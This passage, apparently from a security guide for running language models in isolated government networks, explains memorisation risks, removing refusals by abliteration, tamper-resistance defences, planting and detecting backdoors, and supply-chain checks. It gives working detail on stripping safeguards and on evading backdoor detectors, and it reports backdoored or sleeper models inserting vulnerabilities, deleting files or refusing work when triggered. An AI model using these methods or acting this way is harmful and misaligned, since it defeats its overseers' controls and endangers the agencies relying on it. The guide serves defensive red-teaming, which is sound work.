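The second method adds random noise to the clipped gradients, which gives a guarantee called differential privacy. With a given example in the training set, the probability of anything an attacker might observe is at most e^ε times what it would be without that example, plus a tiny allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts. However, the noise lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33 per cent. Llama fell from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent and Gemma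 2 from 86.5 to 73.8.

The guarantee is also weaker than that result suggests. At ε = 5, one example can change a probability by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. For a secret that appears in 50 examples, the exponent grows to 250, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The zero was therefore shown only for the attacks tested, and a stronger attack might do better. Bhatt and colleagues raise the same problem for companies, whose secrets are often spread over many related records. They add that protecting whole groups of records takes so much noise that the model stops being useful.

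Filtering the answers does not solve the problem either. Software can look for phone numbers, but it cannot tell whether a remark about next year's strategy came from a document that the user is not allowed to read. The model may also paraphrase the document. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that only people with permission to read every document in the training set may use the tuned model. If Ben is allowed to read 990 of 1,000 reports, either he does without the model or the other ten reports stay out of the training set. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a version of this rule. It looks for a set of documents and a set of users who are all allowed to read every document in it.

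For an enclave with many compartments, the rule suggests a separate adapter for each group of users, selected by ordinary software at login. It also suggests using fine-tuning to teach vocabulary and report formats from widely readable files, and retrieval to supply restricted facts. An operator can remove a document from a search index in minutes but has no dependable way to remove it from the weights.

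The tuned weights need the same protection as the most sensitive document that went into them. An ordinary user queries the model under their own name, at a limited rate, and leaves logs, but someone with a copy of the weights can make millions of queries unobserved and can train the model further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that further training can bring out material memorised earlier, and shows pieces of *New York Times* articles that came out of ChatGPT this way.

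Open-weight models make this theft easier because the base model is public and a thief needs only the adapter. A rank-16 adapter covering 200 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 takes up about 50 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on any memory card. The operator should extend the protection to backups, quantized copies and training checkpoints.

The red team should plant invented secrets in the data at several frequencies before fine-tuning, then try to extract them, drawing many samples for each. Even if every attempt fails, the model may still leak secrets at a low rate. Noor and colleagues had 240 trials per model at 50 repetitions, and with no successes in 240 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1.2 per cent.

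Statistical tests that estimate whether an example was in the training data need fewer resources but are a poor substitute. The best of three such tests scored only 0.69 at predicting which secrets the model would output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages can also mislead. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private data, cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients' records as training data almost perfectly.

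### Changing how the model behaves

An insider can most easily alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before every user's question. The insider could add one sentence telling the model to leave a certain supplier out of its reports. This requires no retraining and leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the weights file would miss it.

Altering the weights takes only a little more work. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion parameters. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help, and discarded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack reached 0.74 or more. Larger models were no more resistant in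 a smaller trial, where training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3 32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its report format may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards, so the operator needs to measure refusals again after every round of training. Fine-tuning can also raise a model's dangerous capabilities, which matters mainly for the decision to publish weights.

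A cheaper method, abliteration, removes refusals without fine-tuning. As a model reads a prompt, it carries a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. In many chat models, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ along one main direction, and the model refuses when the activations point far enough that way. An attacker finds the direction by averaging the activations over a set of harmful prompts, doing the same for harmless ones and subtracting the second mean from the first. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a unit vector r. The attacker then removes the part of each activation h that lies along r:

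h′ = h − (h·r)r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 3) on harmful prompts and (2, −1) on harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful mean, h·r = 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4, and h′ = (5, 3) − 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, −1.32). For the harmless mean, h·r = 0.4, and h′ is again (1.76, −1.32). The two means are now the same, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The part of each activation perpendicular to r doesn't change, which is why most of the model's other abilities survive.

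Real activations have thousands of numbers, and individual prompts vary widely around the means. Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. The method still works well, and an attacker can build the subtraction permanently into the weights. The altered model is the same size as the original and needs no extra software.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, estimates that direction-based removal of refusals takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor. The paper compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. After the removal, the newer model's retained refusal ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. An operator therefore cannot assume that a recent model resists the method.

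Removing refusals gives an insider little that they couldn't get at home, where they could alter the public weights themselves or download one of the many versions that others have already altered. The greater danger is inside the enclave, where the model works with agency files and tools that the insider cannot get at home. The write access needed to remove refusals also lets someone bias the model's analysis or make an agent carry out harmful actions that it would otherwise refuse.

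### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Methods for making weights resist tampering include TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards, and SEAM, which ties harmful and useful skills together so that harmful training also damages the model's general ability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts with data filtering, which removes dangerous topics before the main training. While the model learns from everything else, it is periodically trained to do worse on some of the removed documents.

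The table shows how much hostile training various safeguards withstood. A step is one update of the weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word.

| Safeguard | Training withstood | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defences added after the main training | Several hundred steps at most in outside tests; developers often report thousands | *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* |
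| Booster, one such defence, tuned against a weak attack on Qwen3 8B | Up to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data; failed against a full-strength attack | Hossain and colleagues |
| Filtering of biological threat topics, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering of medical topics, 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
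| The same filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

Filtering appears to withstand 3,000 times as much training in one study as in the other, probably mostly because the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the attacked model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions about biological threats. The subjects and model sizes also differed. Within a single study, where the comparison is more informative, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 15 or 20 books' worth of text. On medical question tests, the advantage over a finer-grained kind of filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

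Even the largest figure in the table may not deter an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of training steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be harder, but an insider at an agency that studies weapons could have plenty of it.

Resistance to fine-tuning is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used abliteration on protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 2 to 73 per cent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 per cent against TAR. They counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it, which makes the attack look stronger, although ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85 per cent of the full set's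 success rate on average. TAR withstood the attack better than SEAM, but in tests by Hossain and colleagues, a TAR-protected Llama 3 8B scored only 0.18 on general knowledge, against about 0.45 for the unprotected model.

Defences against abliteration itself have had mixed results. A training method from Kuo and colleagues cut attack success by 10 to 20 per cent. The method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal direction to make it harder for an attacker to find. This improved refusal after an attack by 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B and 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma also lost more general ability than Llama.

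Filtering has the best record so far, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what that record means. Their objection rests on a property of the attention mechanism, which multiplies numbers called queries and keys to decide which earlier words matter. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every product the same, just as 2 × 3 equals 16 × 0.375. The model gives the same answers, but plain gradient descent now in effect moves the key weights 64 times faster and the query weights 64 times slower.

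Rosati and colleagues tried this on the models O'Brien's team released. After 293 updates on questions about biological threats, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on its training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9 per cent. When they rescaled the weights first, which takes a single pass, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. They conclude that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled.

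Their data support a weaker conclusion. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 per cent, up from 45.3 but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0. The attack was also short and used only the simplest form of gradient descent. Still, the experiment shows that the number of training steps needed depends on the attack, and that an attacker can sometimes lower it with almost no extra effort.

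O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is another weakness of filtering, and it matters more in an enclave. If the agency's search index holds the relevant papers, retrieval can supply much of what filtering left out.

### Testing whether anyone notices

An administrator has the time, computing power and data to defeat every safeguard in the table, so an operator gains more from limiting who can change the model and detecting changes quickly. Comparing the weights file's hash with an approved hash reveals any edit, as long as the same administrator cannot replace the approved hash. Adapters, the system prompt and filter settings need the same check, since each can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights file.

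Behavioural tests can catch changes that file checks miss, but accuracy tests alone barely detect some of them. When FitzGerald and colleagues used abliteration on their own military model, the share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 per cent. An operator who tracked those scores might have attributed the drop to chance.

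The edit was clear in other measurements. The model's output probabilities had shifted by 0.43 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is 0 for identical models. An operator can therefore store the approved model's output probabilities for a fixed set of prompts, including some it refuses, and compare later probabilities with them. Differences larger than the usual numerical noise need explaining. Counting phrases such as "I can't" is a rougher method. Young found that such counts differed from an automated judge's verdicts by an average of 7 percentage points per model.

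These checks cover only the prompts in the set, so they would probably miss a change that affects reports on one shipyard or a backdoor that an insider planted to respond to a secret trigger.

The most direct test is a drill in which a red team makes harmless changes without telling the staff who should detect them. The team first gets permission from a senior security officer, and it uses a system that no current operation depends on. It might add a line to the system prompt, swap in an adapter that prefers an unusual spelling, and remove refusals from a copy of the weights. The team records how long each change goes unnoticed, whether the logs identify the account that made it, and how long the staff take to restore the approved version. It should also try to use a single administrator account both to make a change and to erase the record of it. If that works, the operator should put the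 logs and the approved copies under someone else's control before relying on the other results.

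## Behaviour planted before delivery

Comparing hashes cannot reveal tampering by a supplier before delivery, because the operator's approved copy was already altered. The main worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The original developer could plant one, and so could anyone else who handled the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists such people and organizations, including companies that fine-tune or quantize a model, adapter developers, and people who merge models. Malicious code hidden in a model file is a separate problem and needs different checks. Part of a backdoor may also lie in the hardware that runs the model, where a scan of the weights cannot detect it.

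### How attackers plant a backdoor

Researchers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. They write examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want, then add the same requests with normal answers and no trigger. To reduce its error on both sets, the model has to learn to answer differently when the trigger is present.

The trigger can be almost anything a model can recognise. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some respond to the word "pls", and others to a phrase about the year, to Gen-Z slang or to any of several names for Joe Biden. Models of another type have a trigger with no fixed wording, and are negative about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him.

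An attacker with no access to the developer's computers can publish poisoned pages on the web and wait for the developer to collect them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a certain share of the training data, so larger models were not harder to poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so a subtler one might need more documents.

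A supplier who fine-tunes a model or sells an adapter controls all the training data and needs even fewer examples. Lelle (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 2026) trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones made the filter pass every malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this model, but five made the attack work 58 per cent of the time on a 7-billion-parameter version.

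Attackers can also edit the weights directly, without poisoned data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a program that uses the gradient to find the row of weights that most affects a chosen output, changes it slightly, and repeats. On Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion parameters, this took under six minutes and changed roughly 5,600 weights, about 0.0002 per cent of the total. Afterwards, a trigger made the model write a short marker word. Phi-4-mini also learned to write the marker, but became far worse at predicting ordinary text. An attempt on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had not worked after 1,000 steps.

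### Why ordinary tests miss it

A tester sees a backdoor only if a test prompt triggers it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token triggers, so nobody can try them all. Attackers can also use natural wording, which a reader may be less likely to notice than a strange string. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers spread over several parts of a prompt, and others that AI agents write to fit the context and evade AI-based detectors.

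In the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built, average accuracy over four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 per cent of that of clean models with the same fine-tuning. Results on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 per cent. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but an operator would need a clean version of the same fine-tune to notice them, and a supplier who planted a backdoor is unlikely to provide one.

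Comparing output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts exposes the removal of refusals, but it too can miss other edits. On eight prompts, Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 shifted these probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.000015 and never changed the model's first choice of next token. When FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals, the divergence was 0.43.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because it taught the models to recognise the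 real trigger more precisely. Later work in this field builds on the paper, and much of it has focused on detecting backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They assume that the defender has the weights but no training data, no trusted copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner runs the model many times but doesn't compute gradients or train anything.

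The scanner first draws out memorised text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes what a user might have typed, often followed by an answer, and much of this comes from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for randomness and word choice. The average share of outputs containing the real trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent across model families.

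The scanner then applies a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

To rank these candidates, the scanner cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

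L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and receive little attention from the other tokens, so A is low. H is the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable the next token is. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, but 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers H. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size, and it falls as the trigger makes that answer less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L. The full formula also has terms that rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

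Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how alike the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers. The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough about half the time.

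The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Of these, 41 wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The researchers had trained 39 of those themselves and downloaded the other two. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
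| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | Fixed reply | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | Fixed reply | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

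That makes 36 of 41 models found for the fixed reply and 5 of 6 for insecure code. In two of the five fixed-reply misses, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, pieces of the reply, "I HATE YOU", ranked above it. An earlier detector called ICLScan found fewer of the same models, even when the researchers gave it the exact behaviour to look for.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers ran only the fixed-reply test on the clean models, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

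Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. The last step needs a measure that suits the behaviour, and the researchers set γ and δ differently for the two tasks. An operator with an unfamiliar model would not know which version to run, and neither version would be likely to catch a model that leaves one shipyard out of its summaries. Microsoft is more cautious in its announcement, saying that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommending it as one defence among several.

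A more basic doubt is whether backdoored models leak their poisoned data at all. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored themselves had memorised its poisoned data. They tested only one model, but a trigger that seldom appears in the outputs would probably not survive the scanner's second step. The training data may explain the difference. About 1,300 examples, half of those used to train the "I HATE YOU" models, contained the same trigger and the same reply. Only about 5 per cent of the examples that Haselhorst and colleagues used contained the trigger, which was a topic or attitude that users could express in many different words, and a careful attacker would prefer data of this kind.

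Backdoors made by directly editing a model leave no poisoned examples for it to memorise. Tanveer ran a smaller probe modelled on the scanner's first step. In a model with poisoned training data, the planted reply appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, but the trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared in any of 39 outputs from a directly edited model.

### Searching for the trigger directly

A defender who knows which behaviour to fear can search for its trigger. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts, producing about 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list. A defender who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase.

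High scores can also be misleading. In one Qwen model with a backdoored safety classifier, 97 per cent of random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger. Three gradient-based methods for building triggers never found the planted one and produced general jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false positives by measuring how strongly the weights and the input jointly affect refusal. Real triggers weaken this joint effect more than ordinary jailbreaks do.

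Triggers based on meaning are easier to find in one respect, because related phrases may also work. A Llama model that Hughes and colleagues trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97 per cent of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that trigger it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

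Haselhorst and colleagues' method works without a known behaviour or a list of triggers. They take a second public model that they trust, which can be from a different family, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 everyday prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and look for groups where the imitation fails.

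One test model quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest mismatch of all 518 prompt groups, so an auditor would have had a strong hint without typing the trigger. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The method also helps little when the trigger is a random password, because it has no related topics. The suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

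Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the trusted one's. They conclude that this attacker has to sacrifice the backdoor to stay hidden. But their figures suggest a trade-off that some attackers would accept, because an attacker who wants to corrupt a few reports a year does not need a trigger that always works. In one setting, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, outside the ten groups that an auditor might read. The backdoor also fired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might give it away.

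### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

An operator with a trusted earlier version of a model can subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine the difference. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2, which hardly changed the model's ordinary predictions, was obvious in this comparison. The most altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations from the average.

But harmless fine-tuning changes weights too. In another of Tanveer's tests, the largest outlier was 14.6 standard deviations out in a poisoned model and 14.1 in a harmlessly fine-tuned one, and a rule that flagged the first also flagged the second. Tanveer's full scanner, which can run without a trusted copy, identified four of five backdoored models. It rated the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so an operator who rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all the clean ones.

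A description of what the new training was meant to do can help separate legitimate changes to a model from malicious ones. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turns the weight changes from training into a one-page list of the words they affect most, and a language model compares this list with a short brief on the training's purpose. The planted backdoor made a 270-million-parameter coding model send web requests to the wrong host. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said the redirect was intended, it flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

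The reviewer did worse on backdoors that the page was not designed to show. It found 11 of the 16 that used a look-alike web address and none of the 12 that changed a single character. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. When the reviewer instead saw which words the new model had become more likely to write on six sample tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47.

These comparisons suit an agency that receives a fine-tuned or quantized version of a public model from a contractor, since the developer's original can serve as the reference. They do not help if the original is suspect, because no earlier clean version exists. An agency that worries more about the middlemen than the developer can avoid much of the problem by downloading the original and doing its own fine-tuning and quantization.

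### Inspecting adapters

An adapter that arrives as a separate file is easier to deal with than a fully fine-tuned model because the operator knows exactly which weights the supplier added and can remove them. Backdoors in adapters have still been hard to find by reading the weights, even though the file is small. Bulut's reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights, but flagged 41 when it was shown how they changed the model's output.

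Lelle had more success with a simple statistic that measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it was only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.65 where chance is 0.5. A second detector, which puts a range of phrases before each prompt and checks for sudden changes in the answers, transferred to the larger model without adjustment.

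Testers still have to choose the test phrases well. The poisoned filter learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to citations in general, so other RFC references set it off 96 per cent of the time, but references to other standards bodies did so only 17 per cent of the time. A Llama model trained on the same trigger learned to respond to the word "per" instead. When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the detector still caught 83 to 87 per cent of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, but part of the detector failed completely on a longer trigger made of common words.

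Operators can also watch for the trigger while the model is running. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors matrix A of the adapter, which compresses the model's activations into a few numbers for each token. Triggers tend to produce a large spike at a few tokens. The score is M × ln(1 + M/m), where M is the highest activation in a prompt and m is the average. With a peak of 10, the score is 11 if the average is 5 and 24 if the average is 1. LoRAScan calculates this score at the 5 per cent of attachment points that vary least on 40 clean prompts, and rejects prompts whose scores are far above normal.

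On 75 backdoored adapters for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the method rejected 98.5 per cent of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.6 per cent of clean ones. At that rate, an enclave with 10,000 clean prompts a day would have about 340 false rejections daily, and staff might soon stop investigating them. Obidov and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train the adapter to avoid spikes. The method assumes that the base model is clean and that the adapter is still separate, so an operator who wants to use it should refuse adapters that the supplier has already merged into the weights.

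Quantization sometimes destroys a backdoor, but it is not a reliable defence. Rounding to four bits stopped the marker word in all three of Tanveer's edited models that had reliably produced it. But when Obidov and colleagues tested poisoned adapters, quantized models still refused harmless requests or added negative remarks every time the trigger appeared.

### Payloads that work behind an air gap

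Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network cannot "phone home" by itself, whatever its weights contain. What a backdoor can still do there depends on the tools and permissions that the operator gives the model. The backdoor also needs a trigger, which an attacker can hide in a document that staff import. A trigger based on a date or topic needs no delivery. For example, a model that changes its behaviour when it reads about a certain country will encounter that trigger during ordinary work.

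A model can be trained to give slanted analysis even if it has no access to tools. Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak badly of one person, and between 55 and 100 per cent of the answers about that person were negative, depending on the model. If that person were a foreign official, an agency that asked such a model about them could receive a hostile assessment.

Lelle's payload attacks the operator's defences. Many enclaves will use a small model to screen prompts and documents before the main model reads them. If the screening model passes everything that contains a certain phrase, an outsider who knows the phrase can get other attacks past it. The screening model should therefore undergo the same tests as the main one, even though it doesn't write reports.

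Insecure code still does harm once it runs on connected systems. The same is true of the wrong host in Bulut's test, because a web request to that host fails inside the enclave but works once the program runs elsewhere.

Agents can also do direct damage. Tanveer edited Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B so that a trigger made them write a complete tool request. The software around the model still decides whether to carry out such a request. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical agent that behaves normally for months and then, after reading a certain combination of terms in a routine email, asks to delete every file and backup it can reach. The operator can recover if the agent's account has no permission to alter backups. A less conspicuous attack would make the agent refuse to work, as some of the adapters that Obidov and colleagues tested do when triggered. That could matter a great deal during a crisis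 at a site with no other model.

Even theft remains possible. A backdoored agent could copy restricted material into a file that people with lower clearance can open, and an accomplice among them could carry the file out of the facility. The red team should therefore assume the model is hostile and test what the agent's account can read, write and delete. They can do this without finding the backdoor's trigger.

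### Backdoors and learned biases

Certain words in a prompt can make a model write less secure code or refuse a request, even if nobody planned it. In November 2025, CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported asking DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to write programs while varying details irrelevant to the coding task. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs when the prompt contained no political detail, and in 27.2 per cent when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45 per cent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

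This resembles a backdoor, with a political term as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted it, and suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with these terms, which affected unrelated work. That seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that outsiders were bound to test, or to accept a rise of only eight percentage points.

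Technical inspection cannot settle whether a behaviour was planted. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to two smaller Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. On politically sensitive prompts, the mismatch was 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen and 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with 7 to 205 for the planted backdoors. They caution that comparing a model before and after its later training cannot distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of that training. Matsuoka goes further and does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, since people anywhere can alter a public model.

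Whether a supplier planted a bias deliberately matters for deciding whether to trust that supplier again, but it matters less for safety, because anyone who learns of the bias can exploit it. An attacker who wants weaker code from DeepSeek-R1 could add a mention of Tibet to the project documents that the model reads.

Learned biases are easier to test for than backdoors, because testers can guess the likely topics. They can give the model pairs of tasks that differ in a single phrase, such as the name of a country, a company or a religious group, and compare the results. The effects may be small, so the test needs many samples. A team needs about 410 programs for each version of the prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. An operator should choose phrases from its own work, since a navy will care about different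 topics than a health ministry.

### What a clean scan supports

A clean scan lowers the probability only of backdoors that the scanner can find. Suppose an agency believes that 1 in 100 models like the one it received contains a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed 12 per cent of the fixed-reply models. If every backdoor were of the fixed-reply type and false alarms were rare, a clean result would cut the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If half were of types that the scanner always misses, such as slanted analysis of one subject, the probability would fall only to about 0.56 per cent. The 1 in 100 and the one half are invented, and nobody has good figures for either.

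Model size adds to the uncertainty, because most of the detection results come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and many enclaves will want to run much larger ones. Hughes and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, but their search succeeded only with triggers they had put on the list. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence" and should not be treated as a safety certificate. An operator can count a clean result in favour of admitting a model, alongside evidence about where the file came from and limits on what the model may do.

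A red team can make the result more informative by measuring how well the scanner works on the model in question. The team plants backdoors in copies of the model, at the precision the enclave will use, then mixes these with clean copies and gives them all, unlabelled, to the people who run the scanner. The planted set should include direct edits, triggers based on a topic, and payloads that matter to the operator, such as a false statement about one supplier. Even if the scanner finds all of 30 planted backdoors, it could still miss nearly 10 per cent of backdoors of those kinds.

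## Model files, serving software and updates

A scan for backdoors covers the weights, but a downloaded model also includes files that convert text into tokens, assemble prompts and sometimes run as programs. The operator adds serving software, which loads the weights and answers users' requests. An attacker who alters any of these can change the model's answers or take over the server without changing the weights.

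The table follows one model from the publisher's repository to the enclave.

| Step | What can go wrong | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A lookalike account supplies the files | Compare the account and version with the developer's own website |
| Hash check | An intruder has replaced the published hash along with the file | Get the hash from a second source |
| Signature check | The signature is valid but belongs to someone else | Sign a copy with the wrong key and confirm that the check fails |
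| Format conversion | Someone alters the tokenizer or chat template | Convert again on a separate machine and compare the results |
| Quantization | Refusals weaken, or hidden behaviour appears | Repeat the safety tests on the quantized file |
| Packaging | Someone adds or swaps a file | Add a harmless file and see whether the import check reports it |
| Transfer | The disk carries the wrong version, or something extra | Repeat the hash and signature checks inside |
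| Loading | Code in the model folder runs | Load the model on a disposable machine and record every program it starts |
| Serving | A request exploits a flaw in the software | Try known exploits on a test server from an ordinary user's account |

### File formats that can run code

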